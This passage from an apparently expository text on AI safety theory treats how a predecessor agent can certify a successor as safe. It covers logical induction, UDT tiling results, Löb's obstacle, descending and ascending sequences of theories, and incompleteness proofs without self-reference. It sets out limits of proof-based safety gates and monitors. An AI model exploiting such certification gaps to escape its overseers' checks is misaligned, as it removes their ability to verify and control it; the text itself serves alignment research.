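$$\mathbb{E}_n\big[\mathbf{1}(\varphi_n)\cdot I_n\big] \gtrsim p_n\cdot \mathbb{E}_n\big[I_n\big], \qquad I_n = \mathrm{Ind}_{\delta_n}\big(P_{f(n)}(\varphi_n) > p_n\big).$$

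The factor **1**(φ_n) is 1 if φ_n is true and 0 otherwise. I_n is a blurred test of whether the later probability exceeds p_n. It is 0 up to p_n, rises steadily to 1 over a small margin δ_n, and stays at 1 above that. With a sharp threshold, sentences like G would cause problems. The sign ≳ means the left side is at least as large as the right, up to an error that shrinks to zero as n grows. For example, on the supposition that it will later give φ_n a probability above 95 per cent, the inductor already considers φ_n at least about 95 per cent likely.

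This result meets the Vingean requirement better than anything above. On day n, the inductor trusts the beliefs it will have on day f(n), even when that day is too far ahead for it to compute those beliefs. However, the theorem gives no day by which the error is small. It also covers only the inductor's own later beliefs, so it does not apply to a successor with a different design.

Suppose a successor takes an action whenever it assigns Good(b) a probability of at least 99 per cent, and these probabilities are accurate. The expected number of bad actions in a thousand is then up to ten. To be confident in the whole run, a predecessor therefore needs a high probability for the single sentence Safe(P). Logical inductors assign probabilities to such sentences, including those without a certificate. If the underlying theory neither proves nor refutes Safe(P), the sentence's probability converges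 to a value strictly between 0 and 1. The predecessor then has a degree of confidence in a case that a proof-based gate could not settle, but it never becomes certain.

### Expected utility instead of proof

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) drop the requirement that an agent prove its actions good. They credit Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and they try to supply the positive result he did not give. By their definition, an agent trusts a later version of itself if it does not prefer to modify that version when it has the chance. A set of properties tiles if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them.

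Their agents use *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. When a UDT agent observes something, it keeps its original probabilities and asks which response would have looked best from the start. One version, UDT 1.1, chooses a complete policy at once, with an action for every possible observation. The other, UDT 1.0, chooses separately at each observation, so it may have to account for other choices that it does not know.

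For UDT 1.1 the result is almost immediate. For any policy that includes self-modification, another policy behaves identically from the outside but has the later responses built in from the beginning. If the world is "fair", meaning that utility depends only on outward behaviour, both policies have the same utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because it evades the Vingean principle. A single calculation determines everything the agent will ever do, so no version of the agent has to trust another.

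UDT 1.0 leaves later choices open, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to choose a red or a green button twice and forgets its first choice before making the second. Choosing green twice earns it $10, choosing red twice earns it $5, and a mixed pair earns nothing. If the agent treats the other choice as independent and thinks it is more than two-thirds likely to be red, it will choose red. Such an agent would have a reason to modify itself, so a tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 has to exclude these cases. An early version of the theorem in the paper excludes them by assuming that any policy at least as good as the agent's own also looks at least as good one action at a time. Demski and colleagues reject this assumption as unjustifiable, because the agent then trusts its decisions merely by believing they are good.

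Their main theorem replaces it with five assumptions. In the table, "now" means the choice that might include a self-modification, and "later" means the choice that the modification would force.

| Assumption | Content |
|---|---|
| Fine-grained fairness | Forcing a later action is worth the same as pretending to force it, given that the later version takes that action anyway. |
| Limited self-modification | A modification fixes the response to one other observation, and that response is not a further modification. |
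| Faith in joint argmax | The agent expects no less when it knows only that the later action belongs to the best pair of actions than when it knows which action that is. |
| Action coordination | The agent is certain that the later version's separate best choice is also the one in the best pair. |
| Knowledge of decision procedure | The agent is certain that its choices follow the rule of UDT 1.0. |

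Under these assumptions UDT 1.0 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action. Suppose an agent could fix today how it will answer a certain message tomorrow. By fairness, fixing the answer is worth the same as leaving it open and giving that answer anyway. Neither can be worth more than the best combination of an action today and an answer tomorrow. By faith in joint argmax, the agent expects at least as much if it knows only that tomorrow's answer will come from the best combination. By action coordination, that answer will also be the one that looks best tomorrow, and the agent knows that it will then choose the answer that looks best. So leaving the answer open is worth at least as much as fixing it.

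The agent has to know, or overestimate, how good tomorrow's answer will be, though it doesn't have to know the answer itself. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing the strength of your next chess move before you have found it, and they call the assumption almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The assumption is particularly demanding when the successor is more capable, because part of the successor's advantage is finding options whose value the predecessor cannot yet estimate.

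The successor in the theorem also uses the same rule, utility function and initial probabilities as its predecessor, and the predecessor is certain about the rule. A predecessor considering a successor of a new design would have to establish much of this some other way. The theorem also does not cover what the agent does to the world. If the utility function is indifferent to some forbidden act, the agent has no motive to change that either, so the indifference persists. Showing that a UDT agent never commits the act would still require an argument about that agent's utility function and code, and the claim would again have the form Safe(P).

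The paper describes its results as mathematical sketches and leaves open how a real program could satisfy the assumptions. The agent has to form expectations about its own expectations, which requires something like the probabilistic reflection of Christiano and colleagues, which is not computable. Logical induction is computable, but it fits badly with UDT because a UDT agent defers to its initial probabilities. A logical inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything, since it has hardly begun to compute.

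Demski and colleagues want an agent that acts on its later conclusions unless it has good reason not to. They illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias. A perfect predictor lets the agent watch some practice tosses, then tosses the coin once for money. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, provided the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. When the predictor considers only what the agent would do after the practice tosses it actually saw, the agent should use those tosses, and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. When the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. A UDT agent with a good prior handles both cases correctly. Demski and colleagues conjecture that certain extra conditions on a logical inductor would let it do the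 same with the results of its own computations, and that a more realistic tiling theorem would follow.

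## Successors that reason in weaker, equal or stronger theories

Approval by proof has two separate limits. Some safe programs cannot be proved safe in the predecessor's theory, and a predecessor cannot endorse the proofs of a successor that reasons in that same theory. Which limit matters depends on the successor. To compare successors, we assume throughout that the predecessor approves them only on proofs in T, a consistent, recursively axiomatised theory that contains PA, and that the specification of violations stays the same.

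### A successor without a theory

A successor that is a simple controller or a trained neural network may never prove anything. Its code and any network weights form a program P, and the predecessor needs a proof of Safe(P). Safe(P) does not mention provability, so Löb's theorem does not apply. T may prove Safe(P), as PA does for the toy controller. T may also fail to prove Safe(P) even though P is safe, as ZF does (if ZF is consistent) for the program that simulates the 215-state machine.

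A network that writes mathematical proofs also belongs here if the predecessor can show from its code that it is harmless whatever it proves. The remaining cases arise when the successor's proofs are the reason for approving it. Suppose that the successor acts only by running programs, and runs a program b only after finding a proof of Safe(b) in its own theory U. The predecessor then needs the claim that such proofs are reliable,

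$$\forall b\,\big(\Box_U\,\mathsf{Safe}(b) \rightarrow \mathsf{Safe}(b)\big),$$

where □_U means "U proves".

### A weaker theory

Suppose the successor reasons in a theory T′ that contains basic arithmetic and that the predecessor's theory T proves consistent (for example, T is ZFC and T′ is PA). The argument that consistency is enough for Π1 claims then works inside T. If T′ proved Safe(b) although b commits a violation, T′ could also verify the violating run, which would contradict Con(T′). The predecessor can therefore endorse all the Π1 conclusions of T′ at once, without seeing the successor's proofs. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, points out that a goal like "do not destroy the world" can be Π1 if a bounded computation can settle, for each time t, whether the world has survived until t.

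Consistency is also exactly what the predecessor needs to rely on the successor's Π1 theorems. Łełyk and Walsh note in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (2025) that even a weak arithmetic proves that a theory is consistent if and only if all its Π1 theorems are true. They call a theory *1-consistent* if it is consistent with every true Π1 statement. This is equivalent to all its Σ1 theorems being true, and also to all its Π2 theorems being true. To rely on the successor's proofs that programs shut down, which are proofs of Σ1 statements, the predecessor must therefore prove that T′ is 1-consistent.

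PA + Con(PA) proves that every safety claim provable in PA is true, but it can't prove that all of PA's Σ1 theorems are true. That would imply Goodstein's theorem, which PA can't prove even with every true Π1 statement added as an axiom.

The successor cannot prove every safety claim that its predecessor can. For example, a program that searches T′ for a contradiction, and misbehaves if it finds one, can be proved safe in T but not in T′. The successor also cannot prove any safety claim that T cannot. If T′ proves Safe(b), then T proves that T′ does, and by the endorsement T proves Safe(b). The successor may still be far more capable in practice, because it may find in a second a proof that would have taken its predecessor a century.

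### The same theory

If the successor reasons in T itself, the predecessor meets the Löbian obstacle. For safety claims, the predecessor would have to prove Con(T), which is equivalent to the endorsement. The endorsement implies Con(T) because an inconsistent T would prove every program safe, including one that T has already proved unsafe.

Some successors cannot be approved on any other ground either. Suppose that S runs every program it proves safe, in parallel so that none delays the others, and that safe programs remain safe when they run together. If T is consistent, S never commits a violation. If T is inconsistent, S will eventually find a "proof" that some unsafe program is safe, and run it. Safe(S) is therefore equivalent to Con(T), and T can prove the equivalence, so T cannot certify S by any method. The two limits coincide in this example because S is itself a safe program that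 T cannot prove safe. They no longer coincide if S has a further safeguard, such as a monitor that blocks every forbidden message, because Safe(S) may then have a proof that does not depend on the consistency of T.

### A stronger theory

A successor that reasons in T + Con(T) can certify programs that its predecessor, reasoning in T, cannot, such as the program that searches T for a contradiction. If T is sound, then so is T + Con(T), but the predecessor cannot prove even that T + Con(T) is consistent. The consistency of T + Con(T) implies the consistency of T, so T would then also prove Con(T), which would contradict Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

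The predecessor would sometimes be right to refuse. Let T be PA with the false axiom that PA proves a contradiction. T is consistent if PA is, but T proves its own inconsistency, so T + Con(T) is contradictory and proves every program safe. *Adversarial problems and the limits of uniform resolution* (Rosko, 2026) shows that a constructive version of arithmetic proves that Con(T) is independent of T if and only if T + Con(T) is consistent. Adding Con(T) as an axiom therefore settles Con(T) but raises the question of whether the new theory is consistent.

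| The successor reasons in | What T has to prove | Does T prove it? | What blocks a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| no theory | Safe(P) | For some safe programs | Incompleteness, where no proof exists |
| T′, which T proves consistent | Every safety claim that T′ proves is true | Yes | Nothing |
| T | Every safety claim that T proves is true | No | The Löbian obstacle |
| T + Con(T) | Every safety claim that T + Con(T) proves is true | No | Gödel's second theorem, since a proof would yield Con(T) |

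### Lines of successors with weaker and weaker theories

Since the predecessor can endorse a weaker theory, one could plan a line of successors, each reasoning in a weaker theory than the last. Let A₀ be PA, and let Aₙ₊₁ be Aₙ + Con(Aₙ). A system that reasons in A₅ can approve a successor that reasons in A₄, which can approve one that reasons in A₃. Each handover drops one consistency statement, so after five handovers the current system reasons in PA. It could still approve successors limited to fragments of PA, but that only delays the end of the sequence.

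A system can leave open how many handovers will follow it. A_ω, the union of the theories A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on, proves that each of them is consistent. A system that reasons in A_ω can therefore choose a successor that reasons in A₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, and the line then lasts for a million further handovers. One can continue the sequence through larger ordinals, but with any standard ordinal notation the line still ends, because ordinals cannot decrease forever.

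A chain of successors also cannot return to an earlier theory. Łełyk and Walsh explain that if T₀ proved T₁ consistent, T₁ proved T₂ consistent, and T₂ proved T₀ consistent, then T₀ could combine these proofs into a proof of its own consistency. For the same reason, two systems with different theories cannot certify each other.

That leaves the possibility of an endless descent through ever new theories. The logician Haim Gaifman asked whether a program could list such a sequence, and the answer, credited to Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay, has two halves:

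- There is a computable infinite sequence of sound, recursively axiomatised extensions of PA in which each theory proves the consistency of the next.
- There is no computable infinite sequence T₀, T₁, T₂, … of consistent, recursively axiomatised extensions of PA for which PA proves the single statement

$$\forall x\,\Box_{T_x}\mathsf{Con}(T_{x+1}).$$

So an endless descent is possible, but only if PA cannot prove that it is one. To see why, suppose that PA proves the displayed statement and can verify that every theory in the sequence contains PA. Let E be the statement that at least one theory in the sequence is consistent.

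1. PA + E proves that some T_x is consistent. It also proves that this T_x proves Con(T_{x+1}), and therefore E.
2. So PA + E proves that some consistent theory contains both PA and E. Hence it proves its own consistency.
3. By Gödel's second theorem, PA + E is inconsistent. In other words, PA proves that every theory in the sequence is inconsistent.
4. T₀ contains PA, so it proves that T₁ is inconsistent. But T₀ also proves Con(T₁), so T₀ is inconsistent.

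### An endless descent of sound theories

Fallenstein's note, which came out of a workshop at MIRI in December 2013, describes joint work with Paul Christiano on a sequence of the permitted kind. For each n, let ψ(n) be the statement that n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, and let

$$T_n := \mathsf{PA} + \big(\psi(n) \rightarrow \mathsf{Con}(T_{n+1})\big).$$

The definition looks circular because each theory refers to the next. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* presents a proof by Will Sawin and Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories satisfies a similar definition.

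If ZFC is consistent, ψ(n) is true for every n, and PA can prove each case by checking whether n codes such a proof. Each T_n therefore proves Con(T_{n+1}). Showing that the theories are consistent is harder, and Fallenstein does this by reasoning about what ZFC proves.

1. Work in ZFC, and suppose that ZFC is inconsistent. Let n be the smallest number that codes a proof of a contradiction. PA can verify that ψ(n) is false, so the extra axiom of T_n adds nothing and T_n has the same theorems as PA.
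2. Going back up the sequence, T_{n−1} has the same theorems as A₁, T_{n−2} the same as A₂, and T₀ the same as A_n. ZFC proves that all of these are consistent.
3. So ZFC proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent. Equivalently, it proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent.
4. Now leave ZFC, and suppose that T₀ really is inconsistent. ZFC can verify this from a finite proof, so by the previous line it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC is then inconsistent.
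5. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is consistent. The others are too, because if T_{n+1} were inconsistent, T_n would prove this as well as Con(T_{n+1}).

It follows that the extra axioms are all true, so the theories are sound.

This does not conflict with the theorem, because for each particular n, PA proves that T_n proves Con(T_{n+1}), but it does not prove this for all n at once. The obvious proof for all n would require PA to prove that ψ(n) holds for every n, which is the consistency of ZFC. The second half of the theorem rules out any other proof in PA.

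The individual cases are enough for a line of successors. Generation n checks its own number and then approves generation n + 1. It endorses every safety claim its successor will ever prove, including the claim that generation n + 2 is safe, so the first approval covers the safety of the whole line. PA does not prove that every generation will be able to approve the next, but if one could not, the line would stop without breaking any rule.

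Each theory in the sequence is slightly weaker than the one before, since T_n proves Con(T_{n+1}) and T_{n+1} does not. But they all prove the consistency of each of A₀, A₁, A₂, …, so successors never lose the ability to prove these statements. Fallenstein adds that the *proof-theoretic ordinal*, a standard measure of a theory's strength, must eventually stop falling.

These theories are artificial. Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, observe that every known example of an endless descent relies on artificial theories. The theories that mathematicians actually use, from weak arithmetics to strong set theories, seem to fall into an order of strength in which every descent ends. Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, regards explaining this as an open problem, partly because nobody has defined "natural theory". A designer who wants an endless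 line of successors would thus have to adopt a specially built theory. That need not require much extra faith. Fallenstein's note describes a variant in which ψ(n) refers to proofs in T₀ instead of ZFC, and accepting this variant requires believing only that the theories A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on are all consistent.

### How much trust a line can pass on

Łełyk and Walsh report that a program can list an infinite sequence of 1-consistent theories, each of which proves that the next is 1-consistent. Each system in an endless line could therefore rely on its successor's Π2 theorems as well as its safety claims. One such theorem might be that a particular program always shuts down.

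A theory is *2-consistent* if it is consistent with every true Π2 statement. Equivalently, all its Σ2 theorems, which have the form "for some i, every n passes a finite check", are true. Pakhomov and Walsh proved that no program can list an infinite sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each proves the 2-consistency of the next, whether or not PA proves that the sequence has this property.

This explains the problem with the button in the procrastination paradox. Version i presses the button if no number codes a certain proof, so the claim that some version presses it is Σ2. Every theory in the series proved a false claim of this form.

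If the theories need only be consistent, each can prove every instance of uniform reflection for its successor, the principle that whatever the successor proves is true. Albert Visser constructed a computable sequence of such theories in 1988. They are not 1-consistent, so some of their Σ1 theorems are false, but all their Π1 theorems are true. A system whose only goal is safety could therefore use even these theories without being misled.

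### Lines of successors with stronger and stronger theories

Successors can also reason in increasingly strong theories, with each one adding the consistency of its predecessor's theory as an axiom. Turing studied such sequences of theories in 1939. At every step, the predecessor has to approve a theory that it cannot prove consistent, so it must base its approval on something other than a consistency proof, such as a belief that T is sound.

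If a program chooses which axioms to add, every theory in the line leaves some such question open, because the union of all the theories is still recursively axiomatised. Rosko proves a general version of this for any computable policy of adding such axioms.

Adding Con(A_ω) to the union A_ω gives the theory A_{ω+1}. But writing Con(A_ω) as a sentence of arithmetic requires a program that lists the axioms of A_ω, and there are many such programs. PA may be unable to prove that two of them list the same axioms, in which case "the consistency of A_ω" can mean two statements of very different strength.

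PA itself provides a simple example. Let P be a safe program without a certificate in PA. Let L be a program that prints the axioms of PA while simulating P on all inputs, and prints 0 = 1 if the simulation reaches a violation. Since P is safe, L prints exactly the axioms of PA. Let Con(L) be the statement that the axioms L prints are consistent. If P had a violation, L would print 0 = 1, so Con(L) implies Safe(P). PA with the true axiom Con(L) therefore proves P safe.

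We cannot learn from this that P is safe, because knowing that Con(L) expresses the consistency of PA requires already knowing that L never prints 0 = 1, which is the same as knowing Safe(P). A gate that accepted Con(L) because L had so far printed only axioms of PA would also approve an unsafe program whose violation had not yet occurred.

Turing proved that for every true Π1 sentence, A_ω can be described in a way that lets the theory at step ω + 1 prove the sentence. His result is called a completeness theorem, but he judged it "of no value" because accepting the description means assuming the sentence. Walsh also says that the added consistency statements contribute nothing to the proof.

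Turing also considered adding the local reflection principle for the current theory at each step. He conjectured that every true sentence of arithmetic is provable somewhere along such a sequence. In 1962 Solomon Feferman refuted the conjecture for local reflection but proved it for uniform reflection. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) gives a simpler proof that also shows where the information comes from. A computable ordering of numbers takes the place of the ordinal, and the theories are extended step by step along that ordering.

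1. For any sentence φ of arithmetic, one can construct a computable ordering that has no infinite descent if and only if φ is true.
2. Adding uniform reflection along this ordering, with one more step at the end, yields a theory that proves induction along the ordering.
3. With that induction, the theory proves φ.

PA can verify that the construction produces an ordering. But adding reflection at every step is justified only if the ordering has no infinite descending sequence, and knowing this amounts to knowing that φ is true.

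The sequences can be short. Feferman's proof needed orderings of length up to ω^(ω^(ω+1)), but Pakhomov and colleagues show that for Π2 sentences, ω + 1 steps always suffice and ω steps sometimes do not. So the true claim that the Goodstein successor always shuts down follows after ω + 1 steps along a suitable ordering. The length needed depends only on the sentence's logical form, so it doesn't measure how hard the sentence is to prove.

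Feferman proved that there are paths, with one description for each computable ordinal, along which uniform reflection eventually proves every true sentence of arithmetic. Fixing such a path in advance would let us follow it for every question. But Walsh notes that no formula of the form "there is a set of numbers such that …", followed by an arithmetical condition, defines such a path, although a formula of this form does define the set of true arithmetical sentences. Identifying a suitable path is therefore harder than identifying all the truths it would prove.

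## Whether the limits depend on self-reference

Gödel's original proof used a sentence about its own unprovability, and people often attribute the limits on certification to self-reference. If they are right, a designer might avoid the limits by banning successors that refer to themselves or to the gate that checks them. But "self-reference" can mean at least four different things here.

| Kind | What it involves | Example |
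|---|---|---|
| Self-referring sentence | A sentence about its own code number | The sentence L in the proof of Löb's theorem |
| Program that uses its own code | A program that computes with its own text | An update that runs the gate on itself |
| Diagonal argument | A proof that applies a procedure to the procedure's own number | The proof that no program lists the machines that never halt |
| Theory about its own proofs | Sentences of T about provability in T | Con(T), or □φ → φ |

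These kinds of self-reference can occur separately. Con(T) is about T's proofs but not about itself. The program H in the proof of the halting theorem does not contain its own code; the proof gives H its own number as an input. Stephen Kleene's *recursion theorem* shows that programs can use their own code: for every computable rule f that turns program numbers into program numbers, some program e computes the same function as program f(e). To get a program that runs a gate on its own code, let f(e) be the program that runs the gate on e.

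### Incompleteness from short programs

The proof that every sound theory leaves some true safety claims unproved used no self-referring sentence, but it relied on a diagonal argument to show that no program lists the machines that never halt. Gregory Chaitin found a proof that replaces the diagonal argument with a count of short programs.

The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(w) of a number w is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints w. The statement K(w) > L is Π1 because it means that no program of at most L bits ever prints w. Let T be a consistent, recursively axiomatised theory that contains Robinson arithmetic.

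1. Write a program that goes through the theorems of T, stops at the first one of the form K(w) > L, and prints that w.
2. The program consists of a fixed part and the number L, which takes only about log₂ L bits to write. So for a large enough L, the whole program has at most L bits.
3. If the search succeeded, this short program would print some w for which T proves K(w) > L. That theorem would be false.
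4. T proves no false Π1 statement, so the search never succeeds. T proves no statement of the form K(w) > L for this L.

Yet nearly all of these statements are true, because there are fewer than 2^(L+1) programs of at most L bits, and each prints at most one number. To turn the statements into safety claims, let R_w be a program that runs all programs of at most L bits side by side and commits a violation if one of them prints w. R_w is safe exactly when K(w) > L. If T contains PA, it can prove this equivalence, so it proves no R_w safe. If we choose w by tossing a coin L + 11 times, programs of at most L bits can print fewer than one in a thousand of the possible results, so R_w is safe with a probability above 99.9 per cent, but it has no certificate in T whatever the tosses give.

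The proof does not let us name a safe R_w with certainty. According to Cheng, Saeed Salehi and Payam Seraji showed that one can compute a suitable L from T, but that no algorithm computes, for every such T, a number w with K(w) > L.

Chaitin's program contains a bound on its own length, but not its own code. The idea comes from Berry's paradox, about "the least integer not nameable in fewer than nineteen syllables", a phrase of eighteen syllables. In 1989 George Boolos based a proof on the same paradox, using formulas instead of programs. Suppose a program M printed every true sentence of arithmetic and no false ones. Say that a formula F(x) *names* n if M prints the sentence stating that n is the only number that satisfies F.

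1. Since M is a program, arithmetic can express "x is the least number that no formula with fewer than y symbols names". Call this formula A(x, y), and suppose that it has k symbols.
2. Let F(x) be A(x, 10k), with 10k written as a product. The numeral for k takes about k symbols, so F has little more than 2k symbols, and fewer than 10k.
3. Only finitely many formulas have fewer than 10k symbols, and each names at most one number. So there is a least number n that none of them names, and n is the only number that satisfies F.
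4. The sentence stating this is true, but M cannot print it, because F would then be a name for n with fewer than 10k symbols.

So no program prints exactly the true sentences. If we let M print the theorems of a sound, recursively axiomatised theory T that contains PA, the proof also yields a true safety claim that T does not prove. T can prove by finite calculations that every number below n has a short name. If T also proved that n has none, it would prove the sentence in line 4. T therefore does not prove the true Π1 statement that no formula with fewer than 10k symbols names n. Unlike Chaitin's statements, this one is about T's own proofs, since "names" now means that T proves a certain sentence.

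Saul Kripke's proof, which Hilary Putnam published in 2000, uses nonstandard models of PA, which contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. Each axiom of PA is equivalent to a statement of the form "for every x₁ there is a y₁ such that for every x₂ there is a y₂ …", followed by a finite check. An increasing sequence s₀, s₁, s₂, … *fulfils* the axiom if, whenever an x is at most sᵢ, some suitable value of the y that follows it is at most sᵢ₊₁. Kripke's statement is that for every n, some sequence of n numbers, all greater than n, fulfils the first n axioms of PA. This is true because the axioms are true and one can always choose the next number large enough, but PA does not prove it.

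1. Take a nonstandard model of PA. If Kripke's statement is false there, PA does not prove it. If it is true there, choose one of the extra numbers as n, and let s be the sequence with the smallest code number that the statement provides for this n.
2. Keep only the numbers that lie below some sᵢ with an ordinary index i. They form a smaller model of PA, because each y that an axiom requires lies only one place further along.
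3. The smaller model contains n but not s. Any sequence in it has a smaller code number than s, so none of them does what s does. Kripke's statement is therefore false in the smaller model.

This statement mentions the axioms of PA but no proofs, and the argument never applies anything to its own number. But it is a Π2 statement, like Goodstein's theorem, so it does not directly give a safe program that has no certificate.

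### Whether explicit examples bring self-reference back

A critic could reply that these proofs only hide the self-reference, and that it reappears when we use the halting argument to construct an example. Let t be a program that takes a number x, searches for a proof in T that program x runs for ever on input x, and halts if it finds one. Given its own number, t halts exactly when T proves that it does not. If T proved this, t would halt, T could also prove that t halts, and T would be inconsistent. So t runs for ever on its own number, and T does not prove it. (Cheng attributes to Kleene the theorem that such a program exists.) The sentence "t runs for ever on input t" is thus equivalent to its own unprovability in T, as Gödel's sentence is.

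The critic is right about this example. A general method for producing a missed claim from the axioms of T has to use those axioms, and the obvious method produces a sentence about what T proves. But most missed claims need not be about what T proves. The statement K(w) > L does not refer to any theory, and a single large enough L works for PA, ZFC and any finite number of other consistent theories. So even if a designer banned every successor that refers to itself, to the gate or to T, some safe programs would still have no certificate.

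### When a sentence is about itself

It is also harder than it looks to say which sentences refer to themselves. Gödel's method gives, for every formula φ(x), a sentence θ such that

$$T \vdash \theta \leftrightarrow \varphi(\ulcorner\theta\urcorner),$$

where ⌜θ⌝ is the code number of θ. An equivalence of this kind is not enough for self-reference. T proves 0 = 0 and also proves that 0 = 0 is provable, so T proves that the two are equivalent, but nobody would read "0 = 0" as a sentence about itself.

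Georg Kreisel showed in 1953 that the choice of φ matters too. By Löb's theorem, the usual sentence that asserts its own provability is provable. But let χ(x) be the formula "x is provable and x ≠ h", where h is the code number of the sentence χ(h). T refutes χ(h), because χ(h) implies h ≠ h. If T is consistent, χ(h) is therefore not provable, and χ is true of exactly the provable sentences. So χ(h) also asserts its own provability in one sense, even though it is refutable.

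In *Varieties of self-reference in metamathematics*, Grabmayr, Halbach and Ye (2023) propose conditions on the coding and on the method that supplies a sentence with its own number. These conditions admit sentences like Gödel's and exclude Kreisel's refutable ones. Halbach and Visser had earlier described how the properties of such sentences depend on the coding, the formula and the method of construction, according to the abstract that Zach (2014) reproduces in *Halbach & Visser*. In *Self-Reference Upfront*, Grabmayr and Visser (2023) find that the coding matters more than logicians usually assume.

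The limits on certification do not depend on how this debate ends. The proof of Löb's theorem uses only the equivalence between L and □L → φ, so it works whether or not L is really about itself. Picollo notes in *Reference in Arithmetic* that an informal notion of self-reference has been enough for results such as Gödel's first theorem, although some other questions need a precise one.

### The second theorem without a self-referring sentence

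Gödel's second theorem is about T's own proofs, but it can be proved without a self-referring sentence. Shira Kritchman and Ran Raz found such a proof, which resembles the paradox of the unexpected examination. A teacher announces that there will be an exam next week and that the class will not know the day in advance. The students argue that the exam cannot be on Friday, since by Thursday night they would know. They then rule out Thursday for the same reason, and so on back to Monday.

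Suppose T contains PA and proves Con(T). Let L be as in Chaitin's proof, and let m be the number of integers w from 1 to 2^(L+1) with K(w) > L.

1. There are more such integers than programs of at most L bits, so T proves that m is at least 1.
2. Suppose that m = 1. Short programs then print all the other integers in the range, and T can verify this by running the programs. By elimination, T would prove K(w) > L for the one that remains. If T is consistent, this contradicts Chaitin's theorem. T can carry out this reasoning, and it proves Con(T), so it proves that m is at least 2.
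3. Suppose that m = 2. T can again verify that all the others have short programs. Since it proves that m is at least 2, it would prove K(w) > L for both of the remaining integers. So T proves that m is at least 3.
4. Continuing in this way, T proves that m is greater than 2^(L+1). But the range contains only 2^(L+1) integers, so T is inconsistent.

This proof assumes that T can prove Chaitin's theorem and can reason about its own finite calculations, which theories containing PA can do.

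Other proofs use models. Cheng describes a short 1994 proof by Thomas Jech that if ZF is consistent, it does not prove that ZF has a model. The proof relies on the completeness theorem, which says that a theory is consistent exactly when it has a model, and it can be adapted to PA. A 2001 proof by Zofia Adamowicz and Teresa Bigorajska uses models in which as many Σ1 statements as possible are already true, meaning that no suitable larger model of the theory makes any further Σ1 statement about the original model's elements true. They show that the statement "PA is inconsistent" is true in such models.

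Visser's *From Tarski to Gödel* (2018) combines this idea with a plan of Kreisel's to derive the second theorem from Tarski's theorem that no arithmetical formula defines arithmetical truth. The main tool is a construction by Leon Henkin that builds, inside any model of PA that satisfies Con(PA), another model of PA and an arithmetical formula that defines truth in the new model. Suppose that PA proves Con(PA).

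1. Add to PA as many Σ1 sentences as possible without a contradiction, and let M be a model of the result.
2. M satisfies Con(PA), so Henkin's construction gives a model M′ inside it. Every Σ1 sentence that is true in M is also true in M′, because M′ contains the numbers of M. No others are true in M′, because we had already added as many as possible.
3. M′ also satisfies Con(PA), so the construction gives a model M″ inside M′. At each step the construction asks a yes-or-no question, and the answers depend only on which Σ1 sentences are true. M and M′ agree on those, so M′ and M″ satisfy exactly the same sentences.
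4. M′ has a formula that defines truth in M″, which is the same as truth in M′. So M′ defines its own truth, and Tarski's theorem rules this out.

Visser's proof contains no self-referring sentence, but the usual proof of Tarski's theorem uses one, a formal version of "this sentence is false". A proof based on Berry's paradox can replace it. Cheng notes that the paradox was used to prove Tarski's theorem before it was used to prove incompleteness. Boolos's argument works almost unchanged if we say that a formula F names a number n when the supposed definition of truth applies to the sentence "n is the only number that satisfies F".

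This still would not satisfy Visser, who wants a proof without diagonal arguments, circularity of any kind, or *majorization*, in which one constructs something that outgrows everything on a list. The argument from Berry's paradox is circular because F is one of the short formulas that F mentions. Visser writes that nobody has a convincing proof of either Gödel's second theorem or Tarski's theorem that meets this standard, and Cheng lists the question for Gödel's theorem as a big open problem. Visser's own argument is not constructive, and he leaves open whether it could be made so.

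James Walsh's *An Incompleteness Theorem via Ordinal Analysis* contains an analogue of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem for theories about both numbers and sets of numbers. Such a theory can state that a computable ordering has no infinite descent. Suppose that T is recursively axiomatised, that every claim of this kind it proves is true, and that T proves this about itself. T can then join all the orderings for which it proves the claim end to end, add one element at the end, and prove that the resulting ordering has no infinite descent. The new ordering is therefore one of the orderings that were joined, so it would have to be longer than itself, which is impossible. The argument uses no self-referring sentence, but it does use majorization.

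### From the second theorem to Löb's

Löb's theorem follows from the second incompleteness theorem in a few lines, by a derivation usually credited to Kreisel. Suppose T proves □φ → φ.

1. T + ¬φ then proves ¬□φ, since a provable φ would be true.
2. T proves φ exactly when T + ¬φ is contradictory, and PA can verify this. So ¬□φ is equivalent to Con(T + ¬φ).
3. T + ¬φ therefore proves its own consistency.
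4. By the second theorem, T + ¬φ is inconsistent, which means that T proves φ.

For a predecessor that reasons in T, let φ be Good(r) for some harmful action r. Suppose the predecessor could prove that if T proves Good(r), then r is good. If it then assumed that r is bad, it could conclude that T never proves Good(r), and so that T is consistent with the assumption. T and the assumption together would then prove their own consistency, which a consistent theory cannot do. So the assumption contradicts T, and T proves that r is good.

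The Löbian obstacle can arise without a self-referring sentence, but it depends on the successor reasoning in the predecessor's theory, T, or in one at least as strong. If the successor uses a weaker theory that T proves consistent, T can prove that every safety claim proved in that theory is true. A designer can therefore avoid this kind of self-reference, and with it the obstacle, by giving the successor such a theory. This change does not avoid incompleteness, because T cannot prove some true safety claims whatever theory the successor uses, even if it uses none.

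### Updates that react to the gate

Moser and colleagues attribute their impossibility results for self-improving systems to self-reference. They give a program p the score J(p) = 1 if it halts on input 0 with output 1, and J(p) = 0 otherwise. A program q improves on p if J(q) > J(p). They prove in Theorem 1 that no gate V that always returns a verdict approves every improvement and rejects everything else.

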